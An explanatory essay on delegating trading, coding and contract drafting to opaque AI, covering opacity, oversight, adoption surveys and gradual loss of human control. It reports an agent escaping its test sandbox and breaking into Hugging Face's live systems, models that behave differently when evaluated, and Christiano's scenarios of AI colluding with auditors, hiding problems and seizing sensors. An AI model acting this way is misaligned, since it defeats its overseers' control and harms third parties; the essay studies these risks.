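# Relying on AI systems that people cannot fully explain in trading, coding and contracts

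## Relying on decisions that nobody can explain

People delegate to an AI system when they let it make or prepare a decision that a person would otherwise have made, whether or not a person approves each case. A system is opaque if people can see its outputs but cannot fully explain how it produced them. People now routinely delegate to opaque systems to trade, write code and draft contracts. They rely on the outputs mostly because these usually turn out well, even though nobody can fully explain why a given order, function or clause came out as it did.

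*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) distinguishes four levels of delegation. In trading, a system at the first level only retrieves market data. At the second it proposes trades, at the third it submits orders that a person has approved, and at the fourth it places and adapts orders without asking. A system at the fourth level is an AI agent, meaning one that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal. The same underlying model can be used at any of the four levels, so the level is a better guide to how much happens before a person looks than to how clever the system is.

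The worry is that people who no longer do the work may lose the ability to judge it, and newcomers may never acquire it. When something goes wrong, the firm that used the system, the firm that built it and the employee who clicked "approve" can each blame the others. If the systems produce more than people can read, firms may use other AI systems to check the output. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, was already warning in the 1990s that computers were eroding accountability, the duty of an identifiable person or firm to answer for a decision and bear its consequences. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* recounts her reasons: many people build each system, everyone treats bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and developers refuse to answer for their products. Opacity makes this worse because even people who want to find the fault may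 be unable to.

### Secrecy, lack of skill and complexity

"Nobody can explain it" can describe several different situations. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article, *How the Machine "Thinks"*, separates three of them. The owner may keep the system secret, the reader may lack the skill to follow it, or the system may be too complex for anyone to follow. Each situation calls for a different remedy, a point Rost (2026) adopts from Burrell in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*.

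Rost's example of secrecy is COMPAS, a statistical tool that some US courts consult to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Anyone with statistical training could assess the model, but the developer treats it as a trade secret. A law requiring disclosure would solve the problem. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) explains why outsiders have little chance of getting around such secrecy by themselves. A competitor can buy an ordinary product and take it apart, but a decision system makes separate decisions about many people, and often only the firm that runs it can see them together.

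When people cannot understand a system because they lack the skill, its opacity depends on them as much as on the system. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) stresses that a program may be understandable in principle and still opaque in practice to the person who has to rely on it. For example, an engineer may understand code that the manager who approves it cannot follow. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) recommends better teaching of computational thinking, and independent experts to advise the people affected by a decision. This kind of opacity can also grow without any change in the technology, if fewer people learn to read code or contracts.

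Complexity is the hard case, and a neural network, the type of program behind today's language models and many trading models, is the standard example. It consists of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the billions of weights in a large language model. It starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts all of them to make the output on example data slightly less wrong. The model's owner can inspect every weight and record every intermediate sum, and the arithmetic is simple. But these records do not explain the model's decisions in terms such as "it sold because a supplier had missed a payment". Reading one weight per second, day and night, would take about 32 years for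 the first billion and reveal nothing useful. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarises Burrell as tracing the problem to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and reasoning on a human scale.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring 2026) adopts a finer division of opacity from the computer scientist Anders Søgaard. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the training data led to the model's weights. Small changes in the data, even in their order, can change the result. Inference opacity means that experts cannot say why a particular input led to a particular output. A trader who asks why the system sold this morning is asking about inference, while a court deciding whether a developer built a model carelessly may have to ask about training as well.

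Researchers disagree about how opaque AI systems are. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the AI company publishes its research on the insides of language models, opens with the admission that "nobody really knows how they work internally". But according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who had helped establish the view of neural networks as tangled black boxes, now thinks most units in them are readable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that this stretches the word "readable" too far. Even if Cammarata is right, knowing what each unit responds to is not enough to explain how thousands of them combined to produce one order to sell.

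Cofone and Strandburg object that the importance of technical opacity is "often overstated", since a firm can disclose a good deal about even the most inscrutable system, such as the character of its training data and its main design choices. Such information is indeed available and useful to a regulator, but it does not explain any one decision. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, distinguishes transparency from explainability in its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Transparency means making appropriate information about a system available. Explainability means the extent to which people can understand how the system gets from inputs to outputs, so a firm can be fully transparent about a system that neither it nor the developer can explain.

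In practice, a decision can be hard to explain for more than one reason. Suppose a fund licenses a trading model from a vendor who will not reveal how it works. If a court ordered the vendor to hand over the weights, the model would no longer be secret, but the fund's compliance officer would still need a way to interpret several billion numbers.

### Explanation and evaluation

Explaining an output means saying why the system gave it, and evaluating it means judging whether it is good. People often do both together with human colleagues, as when they ask an analyst why she wants to sell and judge her advice partly by the answer. But a decision can be bad even when the explanation is truthful, such as when a lender says it refused a loan because of the applicant's postcode. People can also evaluate an output without an explanation. For example, a chess player can confirm that a line of play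 ends in checkmate without knowing how the computer found it.

Hatherley and colleagues, who write about medicine, report critics' argument that a true account of how a model reached its output does not show that anyone should accept the output. They also note that when a system's reasoning is hidden, information about its reliability can help a doctor justify accepting or overriding it. Human explanations do not set a very high standard, since experts' accounts of their own judgments often do not match the process that produced them.

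Still, good results cannot fully replace explanations. An applicant whom a bank turns down wants to know why, and the bank's average accuracy does not explain the refusal. But explanations can go out of date. In an experiment on credit data, Han found that a routine update to a model moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, just enough to cross the approval threshold. An auditor who had only the updated model could not reproduce the earlier refusal, and the updated model's explanation did not account for it. Many explanations are also post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the output, and they may not match what the system did.

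### A trade, a function and a clause

How far evaluation can replace explanation depends on how soon errors appear, which differs a great deal between trading, coding and contract work.

If an AI system sells a company's shares at ten in the morning and the price has dropped 3% by noon, that doesn't prove the trade was a good decision. The price may have dropped for reasons unconnected with anything in the system's calculation. Only a long record can separate skill from luck. A system that truly wins 52% of its trades, with wins and losses of equal size, has a two-point advantage over a coin that wins 50%. Over n independent trades, the standard error of the coin's win rate is 0.5/√n, so it takes about 2,500 trades for that advantage to equal two standard errors. A high-frequency trading firm may make that many trades in a morning, but a fund that makes twenty large bets a year would need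 125 years.

A firm is more likely to mistake luck for skill when it searches through many strategies. Of 1,000 strategies with no skill, about 23 will clear the same bar by luck, and a firm that keeps the best performers will keep those. A related fault is overfitting, where a model does well on the data it learned from and badly on new data. The Financial Stability Board cites evidence that AI models can be more prone to it than other quantitative methods. Some strategies earn a little nearly every day and lose a fortune once a decade, so nine good years are almost no evidence that they make money overall.

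One of the Board's case studies shows that a firm can decide whether to use a model without explaining any of its individual outputs. A large international bank built a machine-learning model for its trading business and expected it to beat the older model, which used no AI. In tests it did not do so consistently, and its training data turned out not to represent the data it would receive in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one. The new model's complexity did make it harder to assess, and this counted against it.

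Code is easier to check in that programmers can run it on cases with known answers, but harder in that they cannot test every possible input. Suppose an AI system writes a function that calculates interest between two dates. A programmer tests it on periods such as a month, a full year and zero days, and sees any error in those cases at once. But if nobody thinks to test a loan that starts on 29 February, for which "the same day next year" does not exist, an error there goes unnoticed until a customer takes out such a loan. Testing every input is impossible because a function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A mathematical proof can cover them all, but it only shows that the code meets its specification, and whoever writes the specification also has to think of 29 February.

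People can check AI-written code by reading it, even if they can't explain how the network produced it. A competent programmer can find a leap-year fault in a function without knowing anything about the network, provided that someone with that skill still reads the code. Trades can't be checked this way, because an order to sell 10,000 shares contains nothing to inspect beyond the order itself.

A contract clause is also a text, but it may go untested for years. For example, an AI system might draft the price clause in a ten-year supply agreement, tying the price of steel to a published index. The clause reads well, a lawyer approves it, and both companies perform the contract without trouble for six years. Then the publisher discontinues the index. The agreement does not specify a replacement, and the market price has doubled, so each side has a strong reason to interpret the gap in its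 own favour. The clause was defective from the day it was signed, but six years of smooth performance gave no sign of it. Most clauses are never disputed, so a drafting tool can build up a spotless record with clauses that have never been tested.

Economists call something a credence good when buyers may be unable to judge its quality even after using it. Cofone and Strandburg argue that AI decision systems are in many ways credence goods. They are not writing about contracts, but a drafted clause fits the description better than most things, and there is often no single right wording to score it against. The Financial Stability Board suggests using subject-matter experts as evaluators where there is no verified "ground truth". For contracts, this means lawyers who read closely and imagine what could go wrong. Contract drafting, where errors surface last, is therefore also the work that depends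 most on human skill, which delegation may erode.

Any evaluation also assumes that a system behaves the same way in testing as it does at work. According to Rost, recent AI models can detect that someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, and full access to their weights is not enough to determine what they will do afterwards. Rost counts this as a separate form of opacity, which Burrell's list did not include.

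### Forms of oversight

A human in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect. The Financial Stability Board considers this suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim, and contract drafting usually leaves time for it. A human on the loop watches the system and steps in only when needed, for instance when it reports low confidence in its output. A trading system that sends thousands of orders a second is too fast for a person to approve each one, so people can at most supervise it in this second way, usually with a kill switch to halt it.

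Neither label guarantees that anyone checks the system's output. The Board asks that overseers have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and advises firms to investigate reviewers who consistently approve what the system recommends. Such rubber-stamping usually results from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

An AI auditor is an AI system that checks the output or behaviour of another AI system. For example, it might review code that another model wrote, or monitor a trading agent's orders and alert a person to unusual ones. The Board accepts that machines may have to do much of the monitoring as firms use AI for more tasks, but holds that institutions and individuals remain accountable. An AI auditor is often a neural network too, so somebody has to evaluate it, with all the difficulties just described.

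People hold five main views on what to do. Some think that relying on AI gradually removes human control, and want to stop this early. Others would require explainable systems for important decisions. A third group would accept any system that performs well enough in tests. A fourth wants a named person to always be accountable, and a fifth would use AI to check AI. These groups disagree about whether people can still find the errors, whether AI auditors miss the same errors as the systems they check, whether a market is sound if each system in it is sound, and who is bound and who pays when AI makes a contract.

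## How much trading, coding and contract work AI does

These disagreements matter more if AI acts alone than if it mostly gives advice that people check. Headline adoption figures do not distinguish between these uses. A bank "uses AI" whether its analysts ask a chatbot to summarise company reports or its AI agent places orders. Surveys that separate advice, drafting and unsupervised action find that advice and drafting are common. Unsupervised action is still rare in large firms, although private investors have been able to hand a brokerage account to an AI agent since May 2026.

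### Use and autonomy in UK finance

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise British financial firms, have surveyed the industry's use of AI four times since 2019. In the third survey, published by the Bank as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of the 118 firms that responded used AI, up from 58% two years earlier. They reported some automated decision-making in 55% of their uses of AI. About a quarter of those uses were semi-autonomous, meaning the system made a range of decisions itself but left critical or ambiguous ones to people. Of all uses, 2% were fully autonomous.

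Much of this AI was fairly old technology. Gradient boosting was the most common type of model, with 32% of uses. It makes a prediction by adding up many small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, accounted for 17%. Even so, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely. These figures are the firms' own assessments. The gaps in understanding were mostly in models from outside suppliers, so secrecy and lack of skill may have contributed as much as complexity did.

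The fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October 2026. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that the survey found 86% adoption of AI but little use of it for autonomous trading. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a *Financial Times* article, reports that 80% of firms have deployed AI agents, 2% give them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than 10% expect agents to execute trades within the next year. Only about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, so 2% is roughly two firms.

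The figure of 2% in both surveys does not show that nothing has changed, because the 2024 figure is a share of uses and the 2026 figure is a share of firms. A large bank with 40 uses of AI, one of them autonomous, would barely affect a share of uses but would count in full towards a share of firms. The 2026 answers support the narrower conclusion that far more firms have adopted agents than have given them much authority.

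Firms also depend more on outside suppliers than they used to. In 2024 suppliers provided a third of all uses of AI, about twice the share in 2022, and about a third of high-materiality uses, which are those that matter most to a firm's decisions and finances. By 2026 the share of high-materiality systems with third-party AI had reached 53%, according to Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. Only 24% of firms in the 2026 survey said they understood these third-party systems in depth, 凤凰网 reports, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about safety. In most firms, then, employees may be approving the outputs of a model that the firm does not claim to know well.

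### Advice and drafting in banks worldwide

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on a survey of 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions. Of these, 352 were financial firms, and the rest were AI vendors and regulators. Of the financial firms, 81% were adopting AI at some level and 52% were adopting agents, though more than half of the firms adopting agents were still piloting them. Four of the five most common uses were back-office functions, such as automating internal processes and visualising data. Only 14% of firms considered AI transformational to their strategy and competitive position.

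It is unclear why the Cambridge figure for agents is so much lower than the 80% in the UK survey. The Cambridge report appeared six months earlier and covers many more countries, but firms may also define "agent" differently. One firm may use the word for a chatbot that can search a database, while another may reserve it for software that completes a task alone. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise treating claims of AI adoption with caution, because there is no clear definition and no agreed way to measure the return. The Cambridge results give some support to this advice. More than half of the financial firms spent under $100,000 a year on AI yet reported high maturity in generative AI and agents, and 55% found it difficult to measure AI's value to them.

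The systems that large banks have described publicly mostly retrieve information or prepare drafts. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (Sisodia, 2026) reviews evidence up to October 2026. JPMorgan's LLM Suite, which gives staff access to language models for drafting and generating ideas, gained 200,000 users within eight months of its release in 2024. Morgan Stanley has an assistant that draws on tens of thousands of the bank's research reports. Its other assistant, Debrief, turns a client meeting into notes, a task list and a follow-up email for the adviser to edit. Bank of America reports that more than 90% of its employees use its internal assistant. All these figures come from the banks themselves, and user counts do not measure how much of anyone's work the assistant does.

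Sisodia argues that firms should delegate more when mistakes do little harm, people can reverse them, and the firm has a strong independent way to check the work. By that standard, it makes sense that AI drafting has spread faster than AI trading. Someone can correct a memo before anyone relies on it, whereas an order that reaches the market has already changed the firm's position.

Evidence on how well AI does this work can also turn out to be weaker than it looked. Sisodia leaves out a widely discussed University of Chicago paper on how well language models analyse financial statements. The paper was withdrawn after a co-author reported inconsistencies in replicating the results.

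### AI inside trading systems

Computers made trading decisions long before language models existed. In the oldest kind of trading algorithm, a programmer writes every rule, such as "sell if the price falls 5% below yesterday's close". A learned model derives its rules from data, for instance by training on years of trading records to forecast the next hour's volume. A language-model agent can read the news, choose which tools to use and follow instructions in ordinary words. "AI trading" can mean trading by learned models or by language-model agents, and people sometimes use it for hand-written algorithms too. A large neural network is harder to understand than a short list of written rules.

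The most detailed account of current practice is *AI in Trading* (2026), from the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB). The FMSB is an industry body that sets conduct standards for wholesale markets, where banks, funds and dealers trade with each other. Its members most often mention machine-learning models that supply one input to a larger system.

One of the FMSB's examples is an algorithm that tries to match the volume-weighted average price, or VWAP. Suppose a pension fund asks its broker to buy 100,000 shares over a day at close to the average price that everyone else pays. If vᵢ shares change hands at price pᵢ in the day's i-th trade, that average is

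VWAP = (p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ) / (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

To stay close to the day's volume-weighted average price, the algorithm should buy more when the market is busy and less when it is quiet, so it needs a forecast of volume. A learned model might predict that 12% of the day's trading will happen between nine and ten o'clock. Fixed rules then buy 12,000 shares of a 100,000-share order in that hour, in small orders. If only 6% of the day's trading happens in that hour, the fund has bought twice as much as it should have by then, and its own orders may have pushed up the price. This can cost the fund money, and nobody may be able to explain why the forecast was wrong. But the model only produces a forecast, so it cannot buy 500,000 shares or start selling.

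Other models are used more directly in trading. A smart order router may use AI to choose which exchange should execute an order, a simple choice that it repeats at great speed. In another of the FMSB's examples, a currency dealer uses a language model to turn news and analysts' reports into a signal of market mood. Language models are slow by trading standards, so the dealer keeps this one several steps away from any client. Closer to the client, the dealer uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to adjust prices as conditions change. Separate controls without AI check every order against limits on price, size and total position before it goes out.

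The FMSB concludes that no AI in wholesale trading is currently fully autonomous, and that firms do not appear to use generative AI, which produces new text or code, in direct trading applications. It bases these conclusions on discussions with practitioners at its member firms, who have an interest in showing that their existing controls are good enough, and it doesn't count the systems in use. However, the UK survey also supports the FMSB's view, and according to 凤凰网, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater forbid AI from making trading decisions on its own.

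Many firms already automate most of their trading decisions, as the FMSB points out, and people supervise the system as a whole rather than choose each trade. Where a firm bars AI from deciding a trade, an older algorithm may well decide it instead, possibly using a forecast from a learned model. The firm can state the algorithm's exact rules but may still be unable to explain the forecast that triggered them.

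### Agents that trade

Some investment firms have agents do the work leading up to an order but not place it. Man Group, a large hedge fund manager, confirmed in mid-2025 that it had deployed a system called AlphaGPT, according to the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers. AlphaGPT comes up with trading ideas, writes the code for them and backtests them, which means calculating how they would have performed on past prices. It does several steps of a researcher's job by itself, though a backtest puts no money at risk. Because the agent can easily test so many strategies, it is easier to mistake luck for skill.

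Professional traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while, St. Clair (2026) reported in November 2026 in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*. Traders have a stake in that forecast, and "a while" could be short. Senior bond traders at a conference in Boston argued that their duties to clients must limit how far they automate, according to *FILS US 2026* (Barnes, 2026). A more capable agent would not by itself remove that limit, because a fund manager who owes clients careful judgment still owes it when software places the orders.

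Private investors face fewer restrictions. On 27 May the American retail broker Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI agents to its platform (Robinhood, 2026). The customer opens a separate account and deposits money, and the agent can then devise a strategy and place orders without the customer's input on each one. At launch agents could trade only shares. Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* reports that Robinhood has since added options, and that Webull, Public.com, eToro and Coinbase offer related services. Its list does not include older brokers such as Schwab and E*TRADE.

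This is the highest of Han's four levels of delegation, and customers are on the loop at most. They receive a notification after each trade, can watch a live feed and can disconnect the agent with one tap. The agent can lose no more than the money in its account, at least while it trades only shares it has paid for in full. But Robinhood warns that AI-driven strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". It also states that it does not control, supervise, monitor or audit the agents, and that customers bear all the risk of the orders. Banks with compliance departments are holding back, so the most autonomous form of AI trading now on offer is used by people who mostly have no such department.

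The best evidence on what people ask AI to do with their money was collected just before these services appeared. In *From Information to Delegation*, Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million prompts that 6,304 people in the United States and India sent to ChatGPT and Gemini between August and October 2025. They trained a model to sort the financial conversations by how much authority the user gave the AI. At the lowest level, the user asks for information, such as an explanation of a tax rule. At the next, the user asks the AI to help shape a decision, for example by recommending a mortgage. At the highest, the user asks it to act, for example by finding the best savings account and moving the money there.

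About half of the users discussed money with AI during the three months, overwhelmingly to get information or advice. Under 1% of conversations included requests to act, so few that Bilal and colleagues added 600 artificial examples, mainly of this kind, to train their model. The participants had volunteered their chat histories and were younger than the general population, so they may have been readier than most to experiment. But people may have refrained from asking a chatbot to move their money because they knew it could not. The study provides a baseline from before brokers accepted agents and may badly understate how much people delegate now.

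### Code

Financial firms have gone further with AI in software than in trading. Software engineering is their most mature use of AI, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, with 42% of firms reporting full deployment and another 33% developing it. These tools range from those that suggest the next few lines as a programmer types to agents that can write a whole program, run it, read the error messages and try again. A firm reporting "full deployment" could be using either kind, and the percentages are shares of firms, not of the code they produce.

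The percentage of code that AI writes is an incomplete measure of its role in coding, and it depends on what one counts. Suppose an AI system writes 900 lines of routine tests and a programmer writes the 100 lines that calculate customers' interest. AI has written 90% of the code, but the customers' money depends most directly on the other 10%. The percentage also changes if one counts only the lines that programmers keep, because they discard or rewrite some of what the AI suggests. It is most informative when reported with what the code does and how much of it a person read before release.

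A programmer can correct or discard AI-written code before it is released, but once it is running, it approves payments or calculates prices without anyone checking each result. If the team releases the code without properly reviewing it, the AI is in practice acting with little supervision.

The Cambridge report warns that AI produces so much code so quickly that manual review is becoming less effective. For example, suppose a team of ten programmers writes 1,000 lines a day and could carefully review 3,000 if it did nothing else. Reviewing its own code takes a third of the team's time. If AI raises the output to 10,000 lines a day, the team can review at most 3,000 of them, even if everyone stops writing. It then has to hire reviewers, release less, leave most of the code unread or use another AI system to review it.

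In the Cambridge survey, 55% of financial firms named the loss of human oversight among the main risks of AI. Traditional banks and insurers were more worried than their regulators were about losing oversight and about "collective forgetting", the gradual loss of skills across an organisation.

Even if a bank forbids AI to decide trades, it can still let AI write part of the algorithm that decides them. According to Sisodia, Goldman Sachs gives its developers AI coding assistants, though that does not show that anyone uses them for trading software. An algorithm written partly by AI may contain no AI itself, but the bank understands it only if a programmer has read the code.

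### Contracts

Legal departments were quick to adopt language models. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, foundation models made up 29% of the models in firms' legal functions, the highest proportion of any business area. This is unsurprising, since legal work is largely reading and writing. The figure measures the share of models rather than the share of work done by AI, so a department with two foundation models among its seven models would reach 29% even if its lawyers rarely used them.

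AI also does contract work when it processes trades, because a trade is itself a contract. The FMSB's examples include tools that review trade documentation, and tools that pick out the key details of a request made by chat or telephone and create a trade ticket, the firm's internal record of the deal. A mistake on the ticket is therefore a mistake about what the parties agreed. If a client asks for €5 million of a bond and the tool enters €500,000, the two sides will probably discover the discrepancy within days, when they compare records. Comparing records would not reveal that a ten-year supply agreement fails to say what replaces its price index if the index is discontinued, so good results on trade tickets are weak evidence that AI can draft such an agreement safely.

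For longer documents, AI mostly produces a draft that a person checks. Sisodia expects junior staff in finance to spend less time writing first versions and more time checking facts, reconciling numbers and making the text defensible. A lawyer who works this way keeps the final say over the contract, but has to notice what is missing from a fluent draft instead of thinking through the deal from scratch. A missing clause is easy to overlook either way, and a polished draft may make it even easier to overlook.

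AI agents can already enter into simple contracts, such as purchases, without a person's approval. Robinhood launched a credit card for agents on the same day as its trading service. The customer sets a spending limit and chooses whether to approve each purchase. If the customer waives approval, an agent told to buy a particular pair of trainers for less than $300 can complete the sale on its own. The agent accepts the shop's standard terms rather than drafting any, and the customer would probably not have read those terms either. The price limit does not stop the agent from accepting a term that forbids returns.

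## The view that reliance on AI removes human control step by step

On this view, people can lose control of AI without any system disobeying them. A firm hands over a little more work because AI does it more cheaply, its rivals do the same, and each decision makes sense for the firm that makes it. After enough of these decisions, nobody can check the work properly or manage without the systems. People who fear this outcome want to act early, while firms still employ staff who can do the work themselves.

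### Losing control without a rebellion

The mathematician Norbert Wiener set out the basic worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Machines act much faster than people, so it may be too late to stop one by the time someone notices it is doing harm. Wiener concluded that people had better be quite sure they give such a machine the purpose they really want. A machine, like a genie in a folk tale, can cause a disaster by doing exactly what someone asked for.

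At a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described how people could gradually lose control to AI without anyone intending harm or any system resisting human control. AI could become so capable, and so much a part of society, that people have to rely on it without understanding it. A president, for example, might be unable to do better than follow an AI system's advice, even without understanding that advice. Altman also fears that a hostile group might be the first to obtain superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that an AI system might resist being switched off.

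A recent incident shows how an AI system can do serious harm while pursuing the goal it was given. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an agent escaped the environment in which OpenAI was testing its hacking ability. Still looking for solutions to the test, it broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions over several days. DeBardeleben objects to the phrase "went rogue" because, on the available evidence, the agent never abandoned its objective. OpenAI had told it to pursue advanced hacking, made it less likely to refuse, and relied on containment that failed.

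*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes harm that is hard to recognise because it looks like success. Machine learning is good at reaching goals that people can measure quickly, because a system can try many strategies and keep whatever scores best. Many things that people care about are hard to measure, so they use stand-ins, such as reported crimes for crime, or wealth on paper for real control over resources. As AI pursues these stand-ins more effectively, they become worse guides to what people wanted. In Christiano's scenario, companies come to profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but their advisers only make them believe that their money is changing anything. Police forces hide their failures, and legislators pass laws that only seem to solve problems.

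People correct the stand-ins until the whole system becomes too complex for them to correct. Meanwhile, they do get richer, so even well-informed people disagree about whether anything is wrong. The second half of the essay adds AI systems that seek influence for themselves. The first half does not depend on them, which makes it easier to believe but harder to test, since its early stages look much like ordinary lobbying and bad management.

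### Firms and markets

Competition drives the process in Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Critch, another AI safety researcher, imagines software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that use it close deals faster, and the rest fall behind. The most automated companies trade more and more with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Goods become cheap and plentiful, and even the companies' board members can't tell whether the companies still serve people or merely keep them content. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and other things that people need but machines don't.

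Critch then retells the story with AI replacing engineers before managers, and with some companies using a coding assistant to build software that negotiates deals for them. The ending is the same, because the pressure to produce more cheaply does not depend on which job goes first or which company leads. If one company holds back, another takes its place. Critch therefore doubts that fixing any single AI system or company would be enough, and suggests reducing the competitive pressure.

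Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that markets have served people tolerably well so far because companies need people as workers and customers. About 60% of US economic output goes to labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of output. If AI did most of the work, most people would lose their main source of income, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. States similarly depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. People also influence states and companies deliberately, by voting or boycotting, but Kulveit and colleagues consider the dependence on human work more important. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

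The law professor Hilary Allen made a narrower argument about finance in *Driverless Finance* (2020), before chatbots were in wide use. Allen argues that learning algorithms can make the financial system more fragile by making it more complex, faster and more prone to many firms making the same move at once. She expects a point after which regulators will have little influence over how firms use the technology, so she wants them to act before anyone can prove harm. For example, they could require approval of financial algorithms before use, or circuit breakers in smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement's terms automatically. Allen wrote the article as a counterweight to the many accounts of the technology's benefits, not as a balanced assessment.

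### Auditing and law

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), Christiano imagines how auditing could fail as a safeguard even if people took it seriously. AI systems run factories and invest money, relying partly on audits by other AI systems. At first people can follow what the systems are doing. Then the factory designs and the arguments for investments become too hard to assess, so people judge them by results. They can see that the products sell and that their savings grow.

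Sometimes an AI adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, or a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. People respond sensibly by penalising systems whenever a fraud comes to light and by auditing the auditors. These fixes work, but they train the systems to ensure that nobody ever reports a problem, whether or not one exists. Eventually, people can't tell whether a factory makes ordinary goods or weapons without asking another AI system. Some AI auditors never find a problem, while others, trained to be more suspicious, always find one but can't demonstrate it in a way that people understand.

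The story ends with machines seizing the sensors and killing or stopping anyone who tries to intervene. The systems are still doing what people trained them to do, which is to produce good reports. Christiano did not offer the story as a forecast. It assumes that making AI systems pursue what people want is harder, and that society handles AI more competently, than Christiano expected. Christiano thought slower progress would significantly reduce the danger by giving people more time to solve these problems.

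In Critch's first version, auditors fail because the automated companies stop using ordinary banks and so leave no paper trail that a person could follow. In another version, regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract business and grow faster, and stricter countries have to do the same or lose importance. Courts in the story do little to help, because antitrust cases depend mainly on whether consumers are worse off, and these consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods. Kulveit and colleagues add that if AI came to draft and interpret legislation as well as contracts, people might need AI to understand the laws they live under.

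### The steps from cheap drafts to lost control

These authors imagine very different endings, but the process they describe could begin in an ordinary legal department:

1. AI does the work more cheaply than people. A first draft that took a lawyer a day takes a few minutes.
2. Rivals adopt AI. A firm that does not has to charge more or earn less.
3. Review becomes the bottleneck. As with AI-written code, the firm can produce more than its staff can read.
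4. The firm cuts review. Most drafts are fine, so this seems to do no harm. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage.
5. Skills fade, because lawyers get less practice and the firm trains fewer juniors. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this can start before AI is able to do the job, because nobody wants to spend years learning something that AI is expected to take over.
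6. Going back becomes costly. The firm would have to hire and train reviewers, and wait for them to become good, while its rivals kept their lower prices.

For society as a whole, the last step could be impossible to reverse. In an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, Christiano imagined people delegating to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. By then, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop them from changing course.

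### A worked example

The decision to cut review does not require anyone to be careless. Suppose a firm signs 10,000 AI-drafted contracts a year and 1% of them contain a serious error. A lawyer's review costs £200 per contract and, to keep things simple, catches every error. An error that gets through costs the firm £10,000. It costs everyone together, including the firm, £50,000, because the other party, its suppliers and their employees lose money too. Multiplying each loss by the 1% chance of an error gives the average cost per contract:

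| | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the firm | £200 | £100 |
| Cost to everyone, including the firm | £200 | £500 |

Dropping review saves the firm £100 per contract, or £1 million a year, but costs everyone together £300 per contract, or £3 million a year. A rival that has already dropped review can charge up to £100 less per contract and still make the same profit, so a firm that keeps review because it is the right thing to do loses business.

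Review is worth its cost c if p × L > c, where p is the chance of an error and L is the loss it causes. If a review costs the firm £200 and an error loses it £10,000, review is worth it to the firm when more than 2% of drafts contain an error. For everyone together, the threshold is 0.4%. Between 0.4% and 2%, the firm will drop a review that everyone together would want it to keep. If AI improves until only 0.3% of drafts contain an error, review is no longer worth its cost even for everyone together, so not every cut in human review is a loss of control.

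But a firm that has stopped reviewing contracts may not know its error rate. It could still check a random 5% of them, which would cost an average of £10 per contract. If it checked 500 contracts in a year, it would find about five errors at an error rate of 1%, and one or two at 0.3%. That is much better than not checking at all, but with so few errors to count, the firm could take more than a year to notice that its drafts had got worse.

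Review also becomes less worthwhile as reviewers' skills fade. If reviewers catch a share d of the errors, review is worth its cost when d × p × L > c. With the original 1% error rate, reviewers who catch less than 40% of errors cost everyone more than they save. A firm could therefore cut review too early, let its lawyers' skills decline, and later show correctly that bringing them back to review contracts would waste money.

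### Objections and replies

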